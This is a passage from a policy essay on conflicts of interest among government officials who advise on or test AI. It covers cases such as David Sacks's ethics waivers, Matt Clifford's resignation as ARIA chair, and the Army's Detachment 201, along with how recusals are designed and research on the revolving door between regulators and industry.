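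The hardest question is whether unvested stock pays for past work. The company gives it to the employee only if she stays, so it is partly a payment for staying. During her year in government, the engineer with $300,000 of units would receive $100,000 that she would have lost by resigning. The lawyers admitted that this was a closer question than letting a year of leave count towards future holiday entitlement. They still allowed it, because the company had fixed the award and its schedule before the government job came up. That is a reasonable reading of section 209, but it doesn't resolve the problem under section 208, because the same $100,000 gives her a reason to care about the share price and to stay on good terms with the company.

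The opinion doesn't cover some of the people the government most wants to hire. The lawyers assumed that the typical recruit would be young and relatively inexperienced, and they didn't consider the more complicated pay of top executives or the stock that start-ups give their staff. But Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports an OPM spokesperson as saying that the government would probably use the opinion mainly for the managers, whom OPM had described at the launch as "senior managers sourced directly from industry". The assumed facts also don't fit a manager from OpenAI well, since the company's shares didn't trade publicly when the opinion appeared. The lawyers might well reach the same conclusion about such a manager, but they haven't yet addressed the question.

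Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that section 208 is "where the danger is". The Justice Department assumed that recruits would stay out of anything affecting their companies, but OPM has said that one of their tasks will be to bring AI into government. Painter said that advising on AI while owning AI stock "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people "who may still be beholden to an outside employer". Before it began recruiting, the administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology staff out of government. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025), Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy, said that bringing in technologists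 was valuable, but that these departures were part of the reason the government needed them.

Brown's objection is a good criticism of how the shortage arose, but it is less useful to an agency that now needs people who have built frontier models, since few of the staff who left are likely to have done so. Painter's objection is harder to answer. In December 2025 Kupor said OPM had "run down all the various conflict issues" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By April he was defending "some modicum of risk" and said that OPM would not put a former private sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). That limit is too narrow, because an engineer can steer a purchase without making the decision, for instance by writing technical requirements that only one company's product meets. The same gap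 could appear in other exchange programmes, because Kupor expects to use the opinion for more of them.

### David Sacks and the limits of a waiver

David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. The government appoints such employees to work at most 130 days in any 365-day period. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) noted in a letter about Elon Musk that section 208 applies to them. Section 209 does not apply to them, so Sacks could remain a partner at Craft and take its pay.

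Sacks wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. A year has about 261 weekdays, so working half of them, about 130, would use up his whole allowance. Any day with more than trivial government work counts as a full day, so to stay within the limit he could have done almost none on his Silicon Valley days. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress asked for a list of the days he had worked. They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The White House said it counted only the days he worked in the role, but the total wasn't public.

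His holdings also required waivers from section 208. The White House issued the first, on crypto, on 5 March 2025. Sacks and Craft had sold over $200 million of crypto assets, including at least $85 million of his own, according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. He kept stakes in private crypto companies worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets, and the White House judged them too small to affect his integrity. The waiver cleared him to work on regulatory issues directly related to his holdings, according to Jacobin's *Trump's Crypto-Invested AI Czar Cleared to Oversee Crypto* (2025).

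A second waiver dealt with AI. Axios (2025) reported in June that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) adds that he had begun to sell interests in about 90 venture funds. He reportedly had sold or was selling "over 99%" of his AI holdings, but outsiders can't check that figure without knowing what the holdings were worth.

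Even if the figure is right, the remaining holdings could be large. Someone who sold 99% of a $500 million AI portfolio would still have $5 million, possibly spread across hundreds of companies. The New York Times found that 449 of Sacks's 708 remaining technology investments were in AI companies his policies could help, according to *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role*. But that count gives a tiny stake the same weight as a large one, and "ties to AI" now describes much of the software industry. Some of the stakes also belonged to his firm. To judge the conflict, an ethics official would need the value of each stake and an estimate of how much a policy would change it.

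Sacks said the job had cost him money because he sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments, as Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported. A person close to him told Loizos that Craft had to clear every AI and crypto deal with White House ethics staff. Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers, but in the crypto waiver the White House wrote only that it had consulted the office and made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's director a month earlier.

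Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for his resignation. Clark's comparison fairly describes the legal effect, since a valid waiver removes the threat of prosecution for the matters it covers. It is much harder to show that Sacks's investments changed his advice. He helped to shape an order against state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order, but he might have supported it without owning any shares. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed Sacks on AI, said that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, which selling shares would not have changed.

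Sacks's appointment ended on 26 March 2026. He said he had "used up" his time, according to DL News, and an official told The Daily Signal that the 130 days he was allowed had not been consecutive. He stayed on as an adviser, becoming co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, where he said he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes 12 of the council's 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that in June he publicly welcomed a cut in the voluntary review period for new AI models, from 90 days in an earlier draft order to 30. The law also allows a looser waiver for special government employees on advisory committees,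 which requires only that the government's need for the person outweigh the possible conflict.

### Collin Burns and the price of giving up equity

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI (the testing centre's name at the time). It then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Some accounts say the White House removed Burns after four days in the post, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that he was still going through the hiring process.

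The department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk. Burns's ties to Anthropic are therefore the most likely explanation, but the department didn't confirm it.

Some reports said that Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job, but this is unconfirmed, and Mitchell doesn't mention his shares. If it is true, he had already accepted the most expensive remedy. The one-year rule would still have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models, which is awkward for the head of a centre that tests only a few developers, but a deputy could have taken those over. If he still had the equity, the ethical case for refusing him was much stronger, because he would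 have had to stay out of most of the centre's work, which its head could hardly do.

Sacks advised on AI policy for 14 months while keeping AI investments. Burns may have given up his own AI investments for a post he then lost. The jobs were different, and the administration never presented Burns's removal as an ethics decision. But other researchers will notice what happened, and some may have millions of dollars in equity to lose. An agency that wants to hire them should finish every other clearance before it asks them to give anything up. If it then withdraws the offer because of a conflict, it should say so and explain why another remedy wouldn't work.

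### Public Citizen's count at the Commerce Department

The wider Commerce Department has many more appointees with industry ties. In *Corporate Capture at Commerce*, written for Public Citizen, Everson and Pasternak (2026) reviewed the financial disclosures of 112 Trump appointees at the department and found that 30 (27%) had conflicts. They looked for "what appeared to be the most egregious conflicts" and checked officials' roles and past employers in other public sources. Another reader could easily have reached a different total, because they didn't say how large a holding had to be, or how closely a former job had to relate to the present one, to count as a conflict.

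They describe 13 of the 30 officials, mostly because of former jobs or clients. Some of the links to AI are loose. Joyce Meyer, for example, oversaw lobbying for life insurers and now supervises the bureaus that produce the census and economic statistics. Jeffrey Kessler has a closer link. As a lawyer he represented more than 50 clients, including Meta, and he now heads the bureau that enforces export controls. Juan Caro once consulted for Scale AI, which wrote a benchmark with the department's AI testing centre, but he works on international and space affairs at the weather and oceans agency. None of the 13 appears, from their titles, to work at the testing centre, so the count is of little use for judging conflicts among the people who test models.

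Lutnick, however, runs the whole department, and his case is the most serious of the 13. He promised to sell all his business interests within 90 days of his confirmation in February 2025 but didn't finish until October. He sold his stake in Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm he used to run, to trusts for his four adult children, and two of his sons now lead the firm. Everson and Pasternak report that Cantor holds about $1.2 billion of stock in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. They also report that Newmark, a property company with one of the sons on its board, has arranged more than $25 billion of deals for AI data centres. As secretary, Lutnick has promoted such data centres.

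Because section 208 doesn't count adult children's interests, the sale may have solved his legal problem under that statute. It did much less to reduce his conflict of interest, since a father may care as much about his children's wealth as about his own. An agency that wants divestment to work should require a sale to someone outside the family.

Everson and Pasternak propose that senior appointees stay out of matters affecting employers and clients from the previous two years, and that the government publish all senior officials' waivers in one database. The longer recusal could keep some of an AI overseer's best people off such matters for twice as long. The database would cost little, but it should include the value of the holdings each waiver covers, a figure missing from the argument over Sacks.

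## Deciding what a conflicted official must stay out of

An official who can't sell a stake in an AI company, or who still works for one, can often take a government job by agreeing to a recusal. A recusal is easy to announce but hard to write well, because it must keep the official out of decisions that affect the company while leaving them able to do the job.

### What to put in writing

In January 2025 Matt Clifford, a British venture capitalist, became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI opportunities. He had direct stakes in about 40 companies, several of them in AI. His terms, published in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), show how detailed a recusal may need to be.

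The main restrictions covered any company with a significant business in AI applications, model training, AI safety tools, British digital skills or computing infrastructure. While Clifford was an adviser, he couldn't make new investments in such companies or take part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in them. He also had to stay out of every public procurement decision. During the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards, he couldn't take part in investment decisions at Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he ran. The department's Permanent Secretary, its most senior civil servant, could lift this last restriction, but only by confirming in writing that he held no commercially valuable secrets about policy for the relevant part of the industry. Clifford also agreed to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty for no more than it was worth when he signed, so he couldn't profit if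 its value rose while he advised.

Most of these terms kept Clifford out of private business rather than government work. This is sensible for someone who advises on a whole industry, because he can still do the job but has fewer ways to profit from it. One general clause, however, required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. Read literally, it could have covered much of AI policy, and the published terms don't explain how to apply it to advice about the whole industry. They also don't name anyone to screen his incoming work or to decide matters in his place.

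A model tester's recusal would need both. Take the engineer who is on leave from an AI company and holds $300,000 of its restricted stock units. An agency that hired her as a tester could write the following terms:

- She takes no part in tests of her company's models or its direct rivals' models, or in decisions about what counts as a pass. This rules out drafting, attending meetings, giving informal advice and seeing results before publication.
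- A named colleague reads each new assignment before she does and redirects any that the recusal covers.
- Another named colleague, who doesn't report to her, decides those matters.
- The person who screens her work logs every assignment, including the ones that went to her.
- The recusal lasts until she has left the company and no longer has any of its stock. For tests of the company's own models, it lasts until at least a year after she left.

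Someone other than the conflicted official has to screen her documents, because she would otherwise have to read one to find out that she shouldn't have. Whoever handles the matters she withdraws from shouldn't depend on her for promotion, since a subordinate can easily guess which result she would prefer. The log should include the assignments she received as well as her withdrawals, because an empty list of withdrawals could mean that no conflict arose or that nobody looked for one.

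The agency also needs a way to settle disagreements about the terms. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk science, tries to agree on a written plan with the person concerned. If they can't agree, ARIA decides after consulting its chief executive or a non-executive board member. ARIA's *Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2024) also covers the interests of siblings, parents and children of any age. A similar rule would have covered the interests of Howard Lutnick's adult children.

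### One company or the whole industry

Suppose the engineer's team has 20 assignments in a year. Four are tests of her company's models, ten are tests of rivals' models, and four are decisions about methods and pass marks for all developers. The other two are unrelated to these tests or decisions.

A recusal that covers only her company removes four of her 20 assignments. But 14 of the remaining 16 could still affect the value of her stock, since her company can gain from a rival's failure or a lenient pass mark. A recusal that covers those 14 as well removes 18 of the 20 assignments.

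A recusal that named only a developer would also let an official with a stake in that developer work on chip policy. A decision about which countries can buy advanced AI chips may not name any developer, but it affects what developers pay for computing power and how quickly foreign competitors can catch up.

Recusing an official from decisions about one company works well in industries with many small firms. A food inspector who owns part of one restaurant can inspect most of the others in a large city, because closing one of them would hardly affect her own. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and they compete directly, so almost any important decision about one of them affects the rest.

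If a recusal wide enough to work would leave an official with too little to do, the agency can try to keep her expertise while limiting her control over the result. ARIA's policy allows for "validation", in which a colleague without a conflict shadows the official's decisions to confirm that she followed due process. This would not be enough for model testing, because a tester could follow every procedure and still stop looking too early. The colleague shadowing her would need the power to extend the test or order a repeat.

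Another possibility is to divide the work so that the engineer suggests ways to get past a model's safeguards, while colleagues run the tests, choose the pass mark and decide when to stop. She could still keep her best idea to herself, and probably nobody would notice. Dividing the work is therefore safest when the team has at least one other tester nearly as good as she is.

### Matt Clifford at ARIA

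Clifford had also chaired ARIA since its creation in 2022. ARIA funds research, much of it related to AI, and buys AI from several providers, including Anthropic, under commercial licences. It doesn't regulate AI developers, so the conflict that arose there in 2026 was about public money and confidential information rather than lenient regulation.

By then he had stepped down as the Prime Minister's adviser. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that his new job was managing director of international affairs at Anthropic, leading the company's work with governments outside North America. He planned to keep chairing ARIA.

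The science minister later described the government's response in a letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed whether he could remain as chair. In August they agreed on restrictions, which the Interim Permanent Secretary of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade approved. Clifford's new job became public on 2 September.

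Anthropic defended the arrangement that day, saying that Clifford would stay out of matters involving the company and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). It also said he could not see ARIA's commercial discussions with the company, which took place behind an "ethical wall" (The Next Web, *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*).

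On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, but Clifford said nobody had asked him to resign.

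Clifford didn't leave immediately. The business and science secretary asked him to stay until 6 November so the government could look for a replacement (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The department set stricter terms for this period.

| Subject | Terms agreed in August | Terms until 6 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions he must avoid | Those that could be considered to benefit Anthropic | Those that could influence the wider AI sector and give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, directly or indirectly |
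| ARIA's dealings with Anthropic | ARIA's executives handle them without him | No new partnerships, and he must avoid papers and discussions about possible ones |
| Information | He must not use what he learns as chair to help Anthropic | The same, and he must keep sensitive government information confidential. ARIA must also avoid sharing sensitive information about Anthropic or the AI sector inappropriately |
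| Use of his position | None published | He must not use it to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile |
| Anthropic's public positions | None published | He must consider whether they conflict with his duties and report any concerns |
| Supervision | The department keeps the terms under review | ARIA reports to the department every two weeks, and its chief executive briefs the board |
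| End date | None published | 6 November |

The August terms may have been stricter than they look, because McDonald only summarised them and the entry on ARIA's dealings comes from Anthropic's account. Descriptions of the terms also differ. McDonald wrote of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, which might include a decision about the whole industry. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Clifford would avoid "any Anthropic-related business", which sounds much narrower.

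The later terms cover the wider AI sector, but only when Anthropic would benefit disproportionately. Suppose ARIA considers funding research that could make computing 1% cheaper for every AI developer. Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British company Nscale in August, and a 1% saving on that amount would be $450 million. Its competitors would save in proportion to their own spending, so Anthropic's benefit arguably wouldn't be disproportionate, and Clifford could take part. The word "disproportionate" probably kept most of ARIA's AI work out of the recusal, but it also excluded the industry-wide decisions that a recusal naming only Anthropic would miss.

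All five restrictions in McDonald's letter rely at least partly on Clifford to recognise a problem himself. McDonald didn't name anyone to screen Clifford's papers or chair discussions in Clifford's absence. The reports every two weeks were an improvement, though there was time for only three or four between the letter of 18 September and the end of the transition. They also only had to cover occasions when the restrictions were used, so a report of no withdrawals wouldn't show whether anyone had checked for conflicts.

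The listed terms limited Clifford's work at Anthropic only in how he used his ARIA position and information. His terms as the Prime Minister's adviser had restricted his private work much more. The department could have asked him to stay out of Anthropic's dealings with the British government until he left ARIA. That would have addressed an overlap that no recusal at ARIA could address. Anthropic might have refused, though, because Britain was part of his job there.

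Recusal also can't erase what an official already knows. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group on AI, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026. Darling didn't show that Clifford had passed on any confidential information, and nobody has alleged that he did anything improper.

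The August arrangement may have been adequate for ARIA's everyday decisions, if its executives made them without him, but it was a poor choice for the chair. The executives still answered to a board that he led, and the public had to trust a barrier that it couldn't inspect. ARIA also had little need for a chair who worked at Anthropic, because many people could chair a research funder. A testing agency, by contrast, may have only one person who can break a particular model's safeguards. Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive, told a House of Lords committee on 8 September that the agency "did not have a role in that decision", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). She also said it was essential for the chair not to have a conflict that impeded the agency.

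The government has explained only part of its reasoning. McDonald named the code of conduct that officials had applied, but he didn't give the standard they used to decide that recusal was enough, or answer Onwurah's question about when it wouldn't be enough. He did ask officials to look for ways to strengthen how the department handles conflicts, and promised to begin the search for a new chair.

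### Detachment 201

The US Army has a similar problem with technology executives who keep their company jobs. It commissions them as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit, where they serve as part-time advisers. The first four, who joined in June 2025, were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil, then of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI developer, Thinking Machines Lab.

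That month Military.com reported, in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), that the four would not recuse themselves from business dealings with the Pentagon. Steve Warren, an Army spokesperson, said that they were "not making acquisition decisions". OpenAI announced a $200 million defence contract within days of the ceremony, and Palantir had a $759 million Army contract for AI development. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported recruiting technology experts, but nearly all criticised how the Army had introduced the unit. Several warned that future contracts with the executives' companies could look like favouritism, even if the companies won them fairly.

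The Army described much stricter rules when three more executives joined Detachment 201 in June 2026. Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, a spokesperson, said recusal was mandatory for "any matter affecting the financial interests" of its members. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) adds that members must file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and that lawyers review each task. Members also can't take part in choosing vendors.

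It isn't clear whether the Army had changed its rules or was only explaining them better, but the difference between the two statements matters either way. A ban on acquisition decisions alone, like the limit in the US Tech Force, would leave an executive free to influence the requirements for a purchase. A recusal from any matter affecting the executive's finances should cover that earlier stage too.

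Reviewing each task also means that the executives don't have to screen their own work. This is practical because they work so few hours for the Army. *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) reports that members must serve at least 112 hours a year. For seven members, that minimum comes to 784 hours in total, less than half of one full-time job. A lawyer couldn't review every task at a testing centre with dozens of technical staff, but could review each new project and every change in its scope.

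The Army's example also shows that a wide recusal can deprive an agency of an official's expertise. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that Sankar couldn't work on any AI programme as a reservist. He said Sankar had instead been "very helpful on talent management". That may well be useful to the Army, but many experienced executives could advise on personnel, and few know as much as Sankar about military AI.

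Outsiders can't easily check how well the recusals work. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits the first group with influencing the analysis of munitions supply data and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, but it doesn't name the officers who worked on each project. If Sankar advised on the munitions data, for instance, the recusal might have been too narrow, since data analysis is Palantir's business. If he didn't, the Army could show competitors that it was applying its rule by publishing a short list of projects and the officers it kept out of each one. The list would reveal little about the officers' finances.

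### Telling people about a conflict instead

An agency that can't do without an official's work may disclose her conflict and let her take part anyway. Experiments suggest that disclosure is a weak substitute for recusal and can make advice worse.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked participants to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar only briefly, but got advice from other participants who had examined it more closely. Guessers always earned more for being accurate. When the advisers were also paid more if the guessers were accurate, they suggested about $16 on average. When the advisers were instead paid more for high guesses, they suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice, but by too little to offset the extra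 exaggeration, so they did worse than those who didn't know.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two explanations. Advisers might exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, or they might feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Their paper *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) found support for both. It also found that people discounted biased advice more successfully when they could compare it directly with unbiased advice.

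Later studies suggest that disclosure doesn't always backfire. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that it made little difference in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and so gave better advice. Sah later found that disclosure could also reduce bias when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first.

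These experiments involved small sums and brief contact between strangers, so the size of the effects may not carry over to government. A professional tester also has a reputation to protect, and her colleagues can repeat her work. But readers of her report would find it harder than the guessers did to correct for a conflict of interest. A guesser who distrusts a suggestion of $24 can choose $18, but a reader who learns that the tester owns shares in the company has no similar way to adjust a finding that the model has no serious flaws.

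Disclosure is therefore most useful before the official starts work, when it may lead her to sell her shares or decline the assignment. If she has to do the test anyway, the agency should publish a second, independent result next to hers. The 2011 experiments support this, and the second result would be valuable even if she were unbiased.

### How to tell that a recusal isn't working

A recusal that names only one company is probably too narrow if the official works on rules, tests or chip policies that affect all of that company's rivals. Her manager can check by listing the last ten important decisions she worked on and asking whether each could have changed the company's value by a few per cent. If several could have, a recusal limited to matters that name the company isn't enough. Another warning sign is that she has gone a long time without withdrawing from any matter, unless her job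 has little to do with the industry.

The agency can check whether an official's recusal is too wide by counting how much of her planned work has gone to other people. No research gives a precise limit, but if she has lost more than half of the work she was hired for, the agency should consider a different job for her or a different person for the job. Frequent requests for exceptions are also a bad sign. So are informal visits from colleagues who need an answer that only she can give, because she is then influencing the work without appearing in its records.

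An agency's inability to produce a log of the matters it screened is the clearest sign that nobody is enforcing a recusal. It is also a warning sign if the official filled in the log herself or the list of her holdings is more than a year old. Permission to take part in a meeting should be dated before that meeting. If many permissions are dated afterward, the official is probably deciding for herself when the recusal applies.

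## Officials who leave for AI companies

An agency that lists the shares its officials own still can't list the jobs they hope to get. American law requires an official to stay out of a company's affairs once she starts negotiating with it for a job, but by then she may have spent two years testing its models while wondering whether it would hire her. Researchers who have studied patent examiners, credit analysts, prosecutors and bank regulators in similar positions disagree about whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient.

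### Two predictions

A government tester who hopes to work for an AI developer might go easy on the company to stay on good terms with it. She might instead be strict, because finding serious flaws would show the company how good she is at testing.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, explain that it depends on why companies hire former officials. If they want someone who can influence her old colleagues, she gains by being agreeable. If they want her technical knowledge, she gains by building it up and using it where they can see it.

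One drawback of this strictness is that officials who plan to sell their knowledge of the rules have a reason to favour complicated ones, as Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) note in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. An agency overseeing AI whose officials had this incentive might write testing standards that only its former staff could interpret.

### Evidence that officials go easy on future employers

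The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Law firms file most of the applications on behalf of inventors, and many examiners later join those firms. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Within each specialist unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones from a firm they like.

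Patent examiners' approval rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for applications from firms that later hired them. The overall approval rate was 63%. The gap remained after Tabakovic and Wollmann accounted for how lenient each examiner was and how successful each firm was overall.

An examiner might still favour a firm for innocent reasons and later join it for the same ones. Several further results make that less likely:

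- Examiners were also more lenient, by about 4 to 7 points, towards other firms in the same postal area as the one that hired them. These were firms they might have hoped to join.
- The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office weren't.

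Patents that examiners granted to their future employers also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests weaker applications got through. Examiners would produce the same figures without any secret deal if they simply avoided annoying possible employers.

Credit-rating analysts judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, and some later take jobs at companies they rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those from other agencies and found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of the other companies they covered. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings, according to Tabakovic and Wollmann. Kempf (2016) studied 229 analysts and found that those who left for banks were more accurate than their colleagues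 overall, but not when they rated their future employers' securities.

The newest study concerns federal prosecutors, who can earn several times as much at a large law firm. Miller and Curry (2026), in *From Prosecutor to Partner*, examined 1,588 criminal cases against companies, which 1,053 prosecutors handled between 2001 and mid-2025. They counted an outcome as lenient if the case ended without a guilty plea or trial, for instance because the prosecutor agreed not to bring charges. They estimate that outcomes were lenient in 37% of cases when the prosecutor later left for private practice and in 30% otherwise. Prosecutors don't get their cases at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the cases, and Miller and Curry don't claim to have shown a cause.

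### Evidence that strict officials get good jobs

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had obtained tougher results while in government. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile in how often a firm did this work was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% increase in the likelihood that the SEC had charged the company's chief executive.

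On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. In both cases the law firm may have been paying more for connections than for skill. deHaan and colleagues also found no systematic difference in the results of lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. This is mildly reassuring about hiring from industry, though the sample was small.

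The study covers cases only after the SEC has filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who persuaded her managers to drop an investigation. Miller and Curry's data include some agreements not to prosecute, which account for most of the extra leniency they found. Both studies may be right, because a lawyer can quietly help a future employer by not bringing a case and can also impress one by winning a prominent case.

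The evidence from banking also points towards strictness, but less directly. Lucca and colleagues collected about 34,000 careers of current and former bank regulators from online CVs. More regulators left for private jobs in periods and states with heavy enforcement, which is the reverse of what one would expect if regulators earned jobs by being lenient. However, heavy enforcement also makes banks want people who understand the rules, so they might hire more regulators at those times even if those regulators had been lenient. Lucca and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence can't rule out distortions on a smaller scale.

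Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what financial firms gained from hiring former regulators. Between 2001 and 2015, a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6% more than its industry's on the day it announced such a hire. In the following quarter, the firm-specific volatility of its share price fell by about 7.5% of its mean. Firms also reduced their borrowing. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines in the two years before or after a hire, and concluded that firms often wanted help managing risk. However, they could count only public penalties, so they would have missed cases where a regulator decided not to give a private warning.

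### Which setting resembles AI testing

No study has measured whether AI testers favour their future employers. Such a study would be difficult because even AISI, which has tested over 30 models, has too few results. To detect a gap of ten percentage points, about the size of the one at the patent office, a researcher would normally need more than 300 results for future employers and as many for other companies. Evidence from other professions will probably remain the best available for years.

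In some ways the patent office is the closest match to AI testing. One person's judgment largely decides the result, and a lenient decision looks like any other. Patent supervisors mostly approve junior examiners' work as a formality. There are also so few frontier developers that a tester could see all of them as possible employers. If she were slightly lenient towards every one, comparing companies wouldn't reveal it.

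But an AI tester is like the SEC lawyers in that the developer can see how good she is. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards has shown the developer the skill it would hire her for. Hoping for a job there may make her search harder, whereas owning shares in the company would give her a reason to find nothing.

The greater risk probably comes after an official who hopes for a job at a developer has found a flaw. She can impress the developer by finding it, then please the developer by calling it moderate or agreeing that it needn't delay the release. It would help here too to divide the work, so that she looks for flaws and someone who isn't hoping for such a job decides how serious they are.

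### American rules on leaving government

Section 207 of Title 18, US Code, mostly limits what former officials may do in a new job, not which job they may take. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* says the law mainly targets attempts to influence officials they used to work with. The table gives the rules that matter most for an agency that oversees AI. The first two come from *Post-Employment*, a guide by the government's ethics office.

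| Whom the rule covers | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving specific parties, such as a test of one company's model | Represent anyone to the federal government on that matter | Permanently |
| Anyone who had such a matter under their official responsibility in their last year | Represent anyone to the federal government on that matter | Two years |
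| Senior officials | Contact their former agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter | One year |
| Senior officials | Represent, aid or advise a foreign government or political party | One year |

A tester could therefore start work the next day at the developer whose model she had just tested. She could repair the safeguards she had broken and, within confidentiality rules, advise her new colleagues on how to deal with her old agency. She could never argue the company's case to the government about that test, but unless she had been a senior official, she could immediately contact her old team about the company's next model.

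Whether a departing tester counts as senior usually depends on her basic pay. The threshold was $172,400 in 2021 and rises with top officials' salaries. Basic pay on the standard federal scale tops out well below that, so the one-year cooling-off rule for senior officials probably wouldn't cover most testers on that scale, however important their work. An agency that wants a cooling-off period for them would have to write one into their terms of employment.

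The rules can still matter to an employer. Covington's *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns companies about recruits who turn out to be unable to do crucial parts of their new jobs. This is an obstacle to hiring someone as a lobbyist, but a much smaller one to hiring a researcher, who may never need to speak to the government.

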